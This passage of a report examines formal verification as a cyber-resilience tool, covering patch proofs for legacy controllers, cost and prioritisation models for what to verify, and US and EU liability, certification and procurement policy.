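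Let P be the old program, P′ the patched one, and T the set of inputs that trigger the flaw. The engineer wants to prove that

P′(x) = P(x) for every input x outside T,

and that P′ safely rejects every input in T. This is much easier than proving the whole controller correct, because most of the two programs is identical. If the patch leaves the registers and memory as the rest of the program expects, the unchanged instructions will behave as before. The equation does not cover running time, so the engineer also has to check that the extra instructions don't make the controller miss a deadline.

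DARPA's Assured Micropatching program funded tools for this kind of repair. One of them, VIBES, from the research company Draper, compiles a short patch, fits it into an existing program, and uses formal verification to check that the patch makes only the intended change. A related DARPA program, V-SPELLS, aims to help developers recover the design of old components and replace them with verified ones that still work with the rest of the system. Both programs have produced research tools, but there is little public evidence that plant operators use them.

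Patches fix only known flaws. They cannot easily add authentication to a protocol, because every device that communicates with the controller would need the same change. A proof that a patch changes nothing beyond the intended fix might shorten recertification, if assessors accept it. Unsigned firmware makes it easier for owners to install their own patches, but it also lets attackers install malicious code.

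### COBOL and ladder logic

Before engineers can prove that a replacement matches an old program, they need to know exactly what the old program does. This can be hard even with the source code. COBOL, which dates from 1959 and still runs many bank and government systems, has an official standard written in prose, and compilers interpret and extend it differently. Consider these lines:

```cobol
01 AMOUNT       PIC 9(5) VALUE 12345.
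01 ORDER-COUNT  PIC 9(4) COMP.

MOVE AMOUNT TO ORDER-COUNT.
```

The second line declares a four-digit number stored in binary. On IBM mainframes, one compiler setting cuts 12345 to 2345, while another keeps the full value because it fits in two bytes. A translation that is correct under one setting could therefore be wrong under the other, so any proof about the program needs a mathematical description of a specific compiler and its settings.

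Researchers could write such a description and test it against the real compiler on many programs, as Anthropic did for Python. They could also reason directly about the machine code, but they would then need an accurate model of the mainframe's processor.

Engineers often program industrial controllers in ladder logic, a language that looks like an electrical circuit diagram. Its international standard is mostly prose, which leaves gaps in the language's definition, and manufacturers implement it differently. Wetzels and colleagues found that most of the systems they examined compile control programs to machine code. Proofs about the machine code could avoid those gaps.

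### Planned replacement

The FBI and EPA advise owners to keep a list of devices that will lose manufacturer support in the next 12 months, with each device's location and retirement date. Owners should replace or isolate these devices, and add other protections if replacement is delayed. New controllers can have signed software, authenticated commands and processors powerful enough to run a verified kernel.

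OT:ICEFALL shows that a security certificate doesn't guarantee these features, so buyers have to ask for them explicitly. Wetzels and colleagues also found that some manufacturers didn't count insecure options as vulnerabilities if those options were there for compatibility with older equipment. If a new controller still accepts unauthenticated Modbus commands, an attacker can stop its pump with the same 12 bytes.

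Replacement is also slow. If a utility replaces each controller after 25 years and their ages are evenly spread, it replaces 4% a year, and 80% of today's controllers will still be running in five years. Until they are replaced, those controllers will depend mainly on the protections that owners put in front of them.

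## Choosing which software to verify first

A utility can buy a controller with verified software only if somebody has already verified that software. Specialists are scarce and proofs need upkeep, so funders and developers have to decide which software to verify first.

### Turning the criteria into a score

The damage from a program's flaws depends on how much harm a single break-in does, how much untrusted input the program handles, and how many systems share its code. The program's size, how often it changes, and how clear its specification is mainly affect how much work a proof takes. The benefit of verification also depends on whether the verified software has a path to adoption, which miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, lacked.

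A simple score divides the expected benefit of a proof by its cost:

score = (N × p × L × f × a × T) / (S + P + U)

N is the number of systems that run the program, p is the yearly chance that an attacker exploits it on a given system, and L is the loss from one break-in. A fraction a of the systems install the verified version, and the proof prevents a fraction f of the losses on those systems. The verified version stays in use for T years. S, P and U are the costs of specification, proof and upkeep. A score above 1 means the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

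The inputs below are illustrative, not estimates for real products, and T is five years.

| | Compression library | Hypervisor | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems (N) | 1 billion | 1 million | 3 billion |
| Yearly chance of a break-in (p) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Loss per break-in (L) | $1,000 | $1 million | $1,000 |
| Share of losses prevented (f) | 90% | 70% | 40% |
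| Share of systems that adopt it (a) | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| **Benefit over five years** | **$3.6 million** | **$31.5 million** | **$54 million** |
| Specification (S) | $0.3 million | $3 million | $50 million |
| Proof (P) | $0.5 million | $5 million | $150 million |
| Upkeep (U) | $0.2 million | $4 million | $200 million |
| **Score** | **3.6** | **2.6** | **0.14** |

The library ranks first, although it has the smallest benefit, because it is small, rarely changes and implements a published format. If only half of its users adopted the verified version, its score would fall to 2.25 and the hypervisor would rank first. The browser changes every few weeks, and nobody can write down everything it should do. Even if AI eliminated the work of writing the proof itself, the browser would score only 0.22.

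The share of losses prevented is easy to overestimate, since an attacker who can't exploit the library may break into the same computer another way. The score also treats a thousand separate thefts the same as one attack that shuts down a thousand hospitals at once. A funder who worries more about the large attack should give extra weight to widely shared code, because one exploit can work on every system that runs it.

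### The cost model of early 2026

Kleppmann argues that, for most systems, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of proof. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates the cost of proof by extrapolating from seL4. For a program with n lines of code and an AI speed-up of s,

effort = 20 person-years × (n / 10,000)² / s.

By this estimate, verifying 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years without AI, 200 with a tenfold speed-up and 20 with a hundredfold speed-up. Forty people who could divide the work perfectly would need 50 years, five years or six months, respectively. Verifying Linux, which has 40 million lines, would take 320 million person-years without AI.

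Two findings together suggest that verification effort grows with the square of code size. Proof length grows with the square of specification length, and in components of seL4, specification length grows roughly in proportion to code size. If effort is proportional to proof length, doubling the code roughly quadruples the effort.

Programs made of separate parts should take less effort to verify. If a program divides into k equal parts, and each part relies only on the others' contracts, the effort is k × (n/k)², or n²/k, on the same scale. A 100,000-line program divided into ten such parts would take 200 person-years without AI instead of 2,000. Kernels are hard to divide this way because so much of their code shares the same data, so seL4 may be a poor guide to the effort other software would take.

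The starting figure of 20 person-years is also uncertain. Trustworthy Systems estimates that its team could build and verify seL4 again in under 10 person-years. In *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, microkerneldude (2016) adds that writing the kernel in Cogent, a language designed for verification, would have saved a third to half of the verification effort.

The formula's accuracy depends heavily on what counts as a line of code, as a second example, CompCert, shows. The essay on cyber resilience lists CompCert at 46,000 lines and six person-years, whereas the formula predicts 423 person-years. But most of CompCert's original 35,000 lines were specifications and proofs. For the 4,600 or so lines that did the compiling, the formula predicts about four person-years, which is close to the real figure.

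According to the essay, AI will most plausibly make verification 3 to 10 times faster over the next few years, unless there is a major effort to accelerate it. AI was already about 100 times faster than people at competition mathematics, but studies of programmers using AI found effects ranging from a 56% speed-up to a 19% slowdown. The essay therefore advises most projects to choose programs well below 500,000 lines.

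### Testing the model against later proofs

The proofs that Anthropic and Theorem published in October 2026 allow a rough test. OpenNET reports that one program has 18,000 instructions. Assuming five instructions per line of C, that is 3,600 lines, which the formula predicts would take 2.6 person-years to verify without AI. Verifying one program of that size for each of the 123 libraries would take about 320 person-years.

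Anthropic lists 15 people on the project, which took a few weeks. If all of them worked full-time for eight weeks, they spent 2.3 person-years, so the speed-up was about 140-fold. These proofs mainly rule out crashes and memory errors, a much narrower property than seL4's functional correctness. If that narrower property is ten times easier to prove, the speed-up falls to 14-fold, still above the forecast.

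The libraries may also have been relatively easy targets. The finished proofs cover 239, or about 3%, of the roughly 7,000 entry points Anthropic counts in about a thousand OSS-Fuzz repositories. Five people completed the Signal proofs in four weeks, which is evidence of a large speed-up on a harder property. Both results suggest that the forecast was too low, but neither shows whether effort still grows with the square of program size.

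Person-years are also becoming a poor measure of verification effort. The post *please measure verification burden* describes human estimates as guesswork and proposes counting the tokens (pieces of text) that a fixed AI model processes to complete a proof. Token counts would make programs easier to compare, but they would leave out the work people do to write and review specifications.

Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modeling and the choice of assumptions because proofs now take less work. This human work therefore matters more when choosing what to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. But Fermat's theorem fits on one line, while relying on the Signal proofs means trusting about 26,000 lines of definitions. A long program with a short specification may therefore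 be a better target than a short program whose purpose nobody can state precisely.

### Published rankings and candidates

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) rates open-source projects from 0 to 1 with its Criticality Score. Securing Critical Projects WG's *Open Source Project Criticality Score (Beta)* credits the algorithm to the programmer Rob Pike. It combines signals xᵢ, such as a project's age, using weights wᵢ and thresholds tᵢ:

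C = Σ wᵢ × [log(1 + xᵢ) / log(1 + max(xᵢ, tᵢ))] / Σ wᵢ.

The age threshold is 120 months, so a five-year-old project already gets log 61 / log 121, or 86%, of the full mark for age.

OpenSSF (2023) concedes that the score mainly measures activity, so inactive projects that many others depend on can rank low. This is a particular problem for verification, because frequent changes raise a project's score and also make its proofs harder to maintain. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* uses the same score to choose projects from outside the foundation. OpenSSF (2022) also points to Census II, a report on the libraries that applications depend on. Its data are closer to N in the benefit formula but give little indication of how much work a proof would take.

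The essay on cyber resilience proposes five smaller targets. The last column applies its formula with a tenfold speed-up.

| Candidate | What it does | Lines | Predicted person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Runs virtual machines for Amazon's cloud | 50,000 | 50 |
| zlib | Compresses data | 55,000 | 61 |
| libcurl | Transfers data over the internet | 149,000 | 444 |
| KVM | Isolates virtual machines in Linux | 150,000 | 450 |
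| SQLite | Stores data in phones, browsers and applications | 156,000 | 487 |

The research organization RAND is funding work on a much smaller target, the WireGuard handshake in the Linux kernel, which sets up encrypted connections for private networks and industrial control systems. The handshake code is only about 1,200 lines long, can be checked against a written protocol, and is directly exposed to the network. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, Galois will try to verify it using Rocq, and the company Math, Inc. will use Lean. If they fail, they plan to publish exactly what stopped them.

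The cost formula predicts that verifying the handshake without AI would take 0.29 person-years, or 15 weeks, but Galois expects manual verification to take person-years. The formula probably underestimates the work in small projects, because engineers have to understand the protocol and model the surrounding kernel no matter how short the code is.

Other proposals name types of software. Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States Part 2 Scaling* (2026) prioritizes software for key critical infrastructure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends formal methods for the most sensitive parts of data centers that run AI models. These data centers would have fixed software and few features, which would make them manageable to verify and maintain. ARIA's list of possible targets also includes the software used to train and run AI. *From Patching Bugs to Proving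 Them Gone* asks applicants for a convincing adoption plan.

ARIA also suggests verifying proof checkers, and *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* gives a reason to do this early. Its author used an AI model to search five verification tools and found confirmed soundness bugs in four of them, including Rocq and Verus. Such bugs can let a tool accept a false claim, and the essay recommends paying people to find them.

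It also supports a proposal by Evan Miyazono, founder of the nonprofit Atlas Computing, for libraries of specifications that many systems can reuse. A specification for a file format, for example, would reduce the work of verifying every program that reads the format.

### Libraries, isolation layers or parsers first

Verifying shared libraries first lets one proof protect many systems. However, a proof about machine code protects only the systems that run that particular build. When different companies compile a library for different processors, a proof about its source code may protect more people, although it relies on each company's compiler being correct.

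Isolation layers, such as hypervisors and separation kernels, limit the damage from code that nobody has verified. Suppose a computer has k exposed parsers, an attacker can take over each one with probability r, and she can then escape its sandbox with probability q. If these chances are independent, she succeeds with probability

q × [1 − (1 − r)<sup>k</sup>].

If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each of 20 parsers, and a 20% chance of then escaping the isolation layer, her overall chance of success is 12.8%. A perfect proof of one parser reduces it only to 12.5%, whereas a proof of the isolation layer that cuts the chance of escape to 2% reduces it to 1.3%. On a gateway with a single parser, her overall chance starts at 1%. The same proof of the isolation layer cuts that to 0.1%, but a perfect proof of the parser eliminates this route of attack.

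Isolation also helps little when the parser already has access to what the attacker wants, as when a messaging app decodes images in the same process that stores its messages.

The case for verifying exposed parsers first has become stronger because AI is getting better at attacking them. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each OSS-Fuzz entry point and found that it took complete control of ten fully patched targets, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had taken complete control of none.

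For a phone or server that runs many unverified components, the isolation layer is usually the best place to start. The parser should come first on a device with few entry points, or where isolation would not protect the data. Shared libraries are good early candidates when they implement a published standard and their developers will accept the verified version.

### Verifying the design instead of the code

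Developers of large systems can verify the design and leave most of the code to tests. Suppose a storage service keeps three copies of each file. It confirms a write once w copies have the new version, and it answers a read by consulting r copies and returning the newest. A read is certain to include the latest confirmed version if

w + r > 3,

because the two groups of copies must then overlap. With w = 2 and r = 2, the design works. With r = 1, a customer might get an old file. This argument is equally short whether the service has a thousand lines of code or a million.

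Real designs also have to handle crashes, delayed messages and simultaneous writes. Engineers can write a mathematical model of these events and have software search it for a sequence that breaks a rule. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* says that Amazon's engineers verified designs this way and that formal verification made them think more clearly about design. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* reports that Amazon also runs automated reasoning on every deployment of S3, its main storage service.

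A verified design can still omit an important step, as the Wi-Fi proofs showed, and the code may not follow the design. But a formal model can be useful long before anyone proves that the code matches it. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a software toolkit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts.

### When rewriting or sandboxing is better

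If memory errors are the main danger, rewriting a program in a safe language is probably cheaper than proving it correct. Translating libcurl with AI at 30 cents a line would cost about $45,000, plus the work of checking the result. The cost formula predicts that a proof would take 44 person-years, even with a hundredfold speed-up. A proof could also rule out logic errors, so it may still be worth the expense for code that checks signatures or controls access. The Great Refactor favors libraries with good tests, which makes sense for translation, but a proof depends more on a clear specification.

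Sandboxing suits programs that change often and need little access, such as a browser's image decoders. A comment on *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* points out that a sandbox's specification can be as simple as "no program inside it can write to a file outside it." Developers could prove this without specifying everything that Linux or the decoder does. They would have to add rules to stop the decoder from reading private files or sending data over the network.

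*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues against using AI to replace popular software wholesale with verified versions. Users often depend on behavior that developers recorded only in old emails and bug reports, if at all, so an AI agent could prove the replacement correct against a specification that omits that behavior.

In a reply, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala argues that this problem will matter less in the long term, because AI could redesign whole systems around simpler goals. For example, it could redesign a nuclear plant to produce electricity safely, instead of reconstructing the requirements of one old program in the plant. That might eventually avoid the problem for new plants, but not for existing ones.

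## Government rules, liability and who pays

The verified compression library in the scoring example would prevent $3.6 million in losses over five years and cost $1 million. But 800 million systems would share that benefit, so each owner would gain less than half a cent per system. No single owner would pay for the proof, even though its total benefit is more than three times its cost. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* calls this a free-rider problem because everyone who uses a popular open-source program gains from a proof about it, while its maintainers bear most of the cost.

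### Why companies spend too little on proof

Companies that sell software can charge for it, but they can still lose money on a proof that would benefit society. Suppose a company makes a controller for waterworks. Over the product's life, there is a 10% chance that attackers exploit a flaw in it and cause $200 million in damage, so the expected loss is $20 million. A $5 million proof would remove the flaw, for a net gain to society of $15 million.

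The company would bear a tenth of the damage, through lost sales and emergency repairs. The waterworks that bought the controllers would bear half. The other 40% would fall on residents and businesses that lose their water and had no say in the purchase. The proof is therefore worth only $2 million to the company, less than half its cost.

Let L be the expected loss that a proof prevents, C its cost, b the share of the loss that the company bears, and R the extra revenue from selling a verified product. Society gains if L > C, but the company gains only if

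bL + R > C.

The waterworks would save $10 million, so they should be willing to pay up to that much more for verified controllers. But they can't easily tell whether a controller is verified, or whether the theorem covers anything important. A rival could advertise an unverified controller as "secure", charge the same price and save $5 million. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 with the example of used cars. If buyers can't recognize quality, they won't pay extra for it, and sellers stop supplying it.

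| Situation | What the proof is worth to the company | Cost of the proof | Does the company pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can't recognize a verified product | $2 million | $5 million | No |
| Buyers can recognize it and pay for their full benefit | $12 million | $5 million | Yes |
| The company is liable for all the damage | $20 million | $5 million | Yes |
| The company is liable for everything but has only $10 million in assets | $1 million | $5 million | No |
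| Buyers can't recognize it, but AI makes the proof cheaper | $2 million | $1.5 million | Yes |

In the fourth case, the company would go bankrupt long before it paid $200 million. It has a 10% chance of losing $10 million, so its expected loss is only $1 million.

Giving buyers better information could help a lot by itself. ETSI, a European standards organization, has published a draft specification that defines common terms and levels of assurance for memory safety. CHERI Alliance's *A new ETSI standard could rewrite the memory-safety debate* explains that the specification would let buyers compare safe languages, protective hardware and formal verification. The alliance promotes one of these technologies, but buyers do lack such a standard. The standard would not help the residents in the example, because they don't choose the controller.

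### US policy since 2023

US proposals to make software companies pay for more of the damage predate the current AI models. According to Brookings, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, set up by Congress, recommended making companies liable for selling software with known, unpatched vulnerabilities.

In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration asked Congress to stop software companies with market power from disclaiming all liability in their contracts, and to set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses. Companies that met stated conditions for secure development would get legal protection, known as a safe harbor. Responsibility would fall on the companies that sell finished products, not on volunteers who had written an open-source component. Congress did not pass such a law.

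In February 2024, the White House published *Back to the Building Blocks*, a nonbinding report that urged developers to adopt memory-safe languages. It recommended protective hardware and formal methods as complements, especially for systems such as spacecraft, where few memory-safe languages meet the technical constraints. It also asked researchers for better ways to measure software security, which would help buyers recognize good products.

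In December 2023, CISA and its partner agencies asked each software manufacturer to publish a memory-safety roadmap, a plan for moving its products to memory-safe languages. Later guidance from CISA and the FBI set January 1, 2026 as the target date for publishing roadmaps for existing products used in critical infrastructure, with an exception for products whose support ends before 2030. Manufacturers faced no penalty for missing the date.

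A 2024 CISA study shows how much work such roadmaps would involve. Of 172 important open-source projects, 52% contained code in a memory-unsafe language, and this code made up 55% of all lines across the projects.

The Trump administration has moved from requirements toward voluntary measures. Executive Order 14144, which President Biden signed in his last week in office, would have required federal software suppliers to submit evidence that they developed their products securely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) notes that the administration has eliminated parts of that order and reversed the push for stricter security requirements on suppliers. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, writes that the administration's March 2026 strategy also departs from the 2023 aim of shifting liability to developers.

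Cybersecurity Dive reports that the strategy includes promises to streamline regulation and "address liability", and that less regulation was the main cybersecurity request from business. "Address liability" could mean more liability for companies or less. It more likely means protection from lawsuits, since it appears alongside a promise of lighter compliance burdens.

The administration has kept much of the technical advice. In June 2025, CISA and the National Security Agency published new guidance recommending memory-safe languages. DARPA continues to fund formal verification and the translation of code into Rust.

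### Government research programs

Public funders have paid for much of the technology in this field. The table lists some of the main programs, including one that develops AI to find and patch flaws rather than prove their absence.

| Program | Sponsor | Aim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS | DARPA | Verified software for aircraft and other vehicles | Ended in 2017 |
| DeepSpec | US National Science Foundation | Verified operating systems, databases and other components | Finished |
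| Assured Micropatching | DARPA | Small, checked repairs to machine code | Produced research tools |
| V-SPELLS | DARPA | Verified replacements for parts of old systems | Produced research tools |
| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA | AI that finds and patches flaws | Held its final in August 2025 |
| PROVERS | DARPA | Proof tools for ordinary engineers | Started in 2024 |
| TRACTOR | DARPA | Automatic translation of C into Rust | Six teams started in June 2025 |
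| Digital Security by Design | UK government | CHERI processors and software for them | Morello boards shipped from 2022; UKRI reviewed the program in 2025 |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA (UK) | AI-assisted verification of important software | Funding call for £20 million closed in July 2026 |

These programs mostly fund research and prototypes, but a verified library usually still needs upkeep after a research grant ends. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for the upkeep of open-source software, though it does not focus on proofs.

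### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes security a legal condition for selling most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess the risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and choose secure default settings. They must also list the software components they use and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

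The Act entered into force in December 2024. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of one, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. The other main duties apply from December 11, 2027.

A manufacturer that violates the essential security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €2 billion, the maximum is €50 million. The fine is a much stronger incentive than a voluntary roadmap, but only to meet the requirements. The Act does not require a proof, so a company can comply by the cheapest acceptable method.

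The Act exempts volunteers who publish open-source software outside any commercial activity. Foundations and similar organizations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines, but they may still have a lot to do. At the seL4 Summit 2026, Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of programming languages, said the Act and AI bug-finding had both disrupted his community from outside. The foundation started in 2019 mainly to promote the languages, and he warned that they could become unusable for serious commercial work if it did not expand its role.

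The Act could also bring money to open-source projects. It allows the European Commission to set up a voluntary system for attesting that open-source software is secure. Manufacturers have to check the components they use, so they might pay for one shared attestation instead of each doing the work themselves. Minutes from the European Commission (2026) show that its expert group treated the system as a priority in July, although the group was still waiting for a consultant's final report.

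### Formal verification in the operating-system standard

The Act states its requirements in general terms, and technical standards fill in the details. A standard becomes a harmonized standard under the Act once the Commission cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Operating system manufacturers can assess their own products if they fully apply the harmonized standard. Otherwise, they usually need an outside assessor.

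June Andronick, the chief executive of Proofcraft and of the seL4 Foundation, found that the draft standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. She told the summit that seL4 would therefore have received no credit for its proofs. Its developers would also have had to add weaker evidence, such as results from a tool that scans source code for memory errors, or rewrite the kernel in a memory-safe language.

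Andronick proposed three additions, covering proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, and the drafting group accepted them. Her original proposal on correctness, ETSI's *Adding Formal Verification as Mitigation for Secure design and development*, includes a test for assessors. A product passes if:

- the documentation justifies the choice of verification tool;
- the specification is a convincing abstract description of the product;
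- the tool produces a proof that the source code conforms to the specification.

ETSI's April 2026 draft, *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), requires manufacturers to list the assumptions behind a proof in enough detail for someone to check them on the actual product.

Under the same draft, verified products get less credit than Andronick's summary suggests. Manufacturers of most products must use either static analysis, which examines source code without running it, or a proof of functional correctness. For more exposed products, such as home routers, phones and laptops, they must also either use one of two kinds of testing for memory errors or write the product in a memory-safe language. A proof does not meet this second requirement, so a router maker with a verified C kernel would still have to test it.

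That extra testing is reasonable for the unverified parts of an operating system but adds less for the kernel. The draft also defines proofs that a product protects the integrity and confidentiality of its stored data, but it does not require them for routers, phones or laptops.

The proof of correctness must also cover "all security-relevant parts" of the product. A manufacturer that verified only the kernel would need to argue that isolation makes the drivers and libraries irrelevant to security, or analyze them separately.

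The standard thus removes one disadvantage of proof but gives companies little new reason to use it. If static analysis and a proof satisfy the same requirement, a company that only wants to comply will choose static analysis, which is usually far cheaper. A developer that already has a proof, such as the seL4 team, benefits most.

These details may change. ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026) is a later draft, which was open for public comment until October 25. cyberresilienceact.eu's *ETSI Opened the Public Enquiry on 17 Draft CRA Product Standards* (2026) reported in August that the Commission had not yet cited any harmonized standard for the Act and had proposed extending the deadline for the product-specific standards to December 31, 2026. Manufacturers preparing for 2027 therefore have to design their products to draft standards.

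### The EU Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities fine manufacturers, and the revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law.

The directive treats software as a product, whether a company sells it on a device, as a download or as an online service. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, including cybersecurity where that affects safety. An injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers cannot avoid liability by contract, and they remain liable for harm caused by failing to supply necessary security updates. If a defect in the product contributed to the harm, a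 hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This would be very hard for a patient whose insulin pump malfunctioned after an attack, because the manufacturer has the code and the records. The directive therefore allows courts to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product violated a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm. If the case is technically too difficult to prove, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Once the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply, a violation could therefore lead to a fine and also help an injured person win compensation.

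Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or loss of private data. In the waterworks example, residents who fell ill could sue the controller's manufacturer. The waterworks could not use the directive to recover its repair costs, and a restaurant that had to close could not use it to recover its losses. The directive would therefore shift only part of the $200 million in damage onto the manufacturer.

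The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into its product is liable if a flaw in the software causes harm. If a volunteer's compression library contains a buffer overflow that disables a medical device, the patient can sue the device maker. This gives device makers a reason to help pay for verifying the library, although each would prefer its competitors to pay.

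Liability under the directive does not depend on the manufacturer's care, so a proof is not a complete defense. A manufacturer could use a proof as evidence that a particular defect did not exist. It can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defense. AI probably weakens that defense, because it would be hard to call a flaw undiscoverable if a $20,000 search with a commercial model would have found it.

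### The debate over software liability in the United States

Most US software licenses limit what a customer can recover, often to the price of the product. Claims by people without a contract are also limited, because US courts generally do not award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. A resident injured by contaminated water might have a claim, but a café that lost a week's business usually would not.

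Supporters of liability argue that a company that makes controllers for waterworks can remove a flaw more cheaply than thousands of waterworks can defend against it. If the company had to pay for damage caused by the flaw, it would have a reason to pay for formal verification.

Critics worry that liability would burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance and legal advice cost $500,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with $5 million in sales, but 0.01% for one with $5 billion. Liability could therefore strengthen the largest vendors. It could also discourage companies from using volunteers' code or publishing details of their own flaws. An exemption for volunteers, like the European one, addresses part of this concern. Lawmakers could also limit liability to products whose failure endangers many people.

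Deciding who caused the damage can be difficult too. An attacker may combine a flaw in one company's product with another company's bad configuration and a patch the customer never installed. Courts already divide responsibility in complicated accidents, but the cost is proportionally highest for small claims.

A duty of care would make companies liable only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. A well-known US test, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, considers a precaution reasonable if

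B < P × H,

where B is its cost, P the probability of harm and H the size of the harm. For the controller, $5 million is less than 10% of $200 million, so leaving out the proof would be negligent if no cheaper precaution worked as well. As AI reduces B, proof becomes a reasonable precaution for more products. Companies could not rely entirely on the fact that their competitors don't use proof either. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

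These estimates are much harder to make in a real case because nobody knows the exact probability of an attack. A safe harbor gives companies more certainty by listing what they have to do. But companies can follow every listed procedure, such as training and code review, and still ship a buffer overflow. If the safe harbor instead requires a result, such as the absence of memory errors, a proof could show that a company has met it. Brookings suggests that some formal methods could provide more objective standards of care.

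But a proof should not protect a company from every claim. Suppose the controller comes with a proof that it has no memory errors, and an attacker still causes damage. If the attacker used Rowhammer to flip bits in memory, the proof's assumption about the hardware was false. The company has a good defense if it disclosed that assumption and had no reason to doubt it for this product. If the attacker sent a valid but unauthenticated command to stop a pump, the proof is irrelevant, and a court should ask why the controller accepted the command.

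General immunity for "formally verified" products would also encourage companies to prove whatever is easiest. Balancer's developers had proofs of two true properties, but neither ruled out the theft. A narrower rule would let a company use a proof as a defense only against legal claims about the kind of flaw the proof covers, and only if outsiders can rerun the proof and read its assumptions.

Recent bills in Congress focus on the makers of AI rather than the sellers of vulnerable software. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have also drafted a duty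 of care for AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Such laws might make AI companies guard their models more carefully, but they would not give the controller's manufacturer a reason to buy a proof. More bills are likely. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and plan legislation on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

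Other proposals would protect companies from liability. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, reports that a telecommunications bill from Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz would set up a group from government and industry to write voluntary security practices. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* that the bill would limit companies' liability and states' power to enforce the law just as AI is revealing more vulnerabilities. Its objection points to a general risk of safe harbors, which is that companies that help write the conditions for their own protection have an interest in keeping those conditions easy to meet.

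The US already has a narrower liability shield, for companies that share information about cyber threats. It expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress acts, and banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The shield encourages one specific action that helps other companies. Congress could give similar protection to companies that publish reusable specifications and proofs.

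### The certification deadlock

A panel at the seL4 Summit 2026 discussed why regulators rarely require formal verification even though many experts consider it the strongest form of assurance. Regulators hesitate because there are too few mature tools, training courses and qualified people. Companies don't invest in these because the market for them stays small as long as regulators don't require verification.

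MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, recommends verified microkernels for embedded devices, but finds no matching requirement in IEC 62443-4-2, the main international security standard for industrial components. A manufacturer that used seL4, a verified microkernel, could still benefit from its isolation, but would get no specific credit for the proof under that standard.

Requiring formal methods in a standard is not enough to create a market for them. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, has required formal methods for decades, but few products have reached it. Most buyers don't ask for that level, and certification is slow and expensive.

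Regulators can break the deadlock more gradually by accepting proof as one way to meet an existing requirement. Aviation authorities already do this. DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, lets companies replace some tests with formal analysis. A company can then save money by using proof for the parts of its software where it works best, while other companies continue to test. The European operating-system standard offers a similar choice, but companies will save money only if the proof replaces enough other work.

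Suppliers can also make certification easier for their customers. Kry10's safety manual for its seL4-based operating system shows developers how to separate a safety function, such as stopping a machine when a person comes near, from the software that runs the machine. A customer can then rely partly on the kernel's isolation when arguing that a fault elsewhere won't disable the safety function.

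### Procurement and insurance

A large buyer can create a market without a new law. If a government committed to buying 10,000 verified controllers and paying $500 extra for each, the $5 million would cover the proof in the waterworks example. Other customers could then buy the same product, and the manufacturer would pay only for its upkeep. Small utilities could do the same by ordering together.

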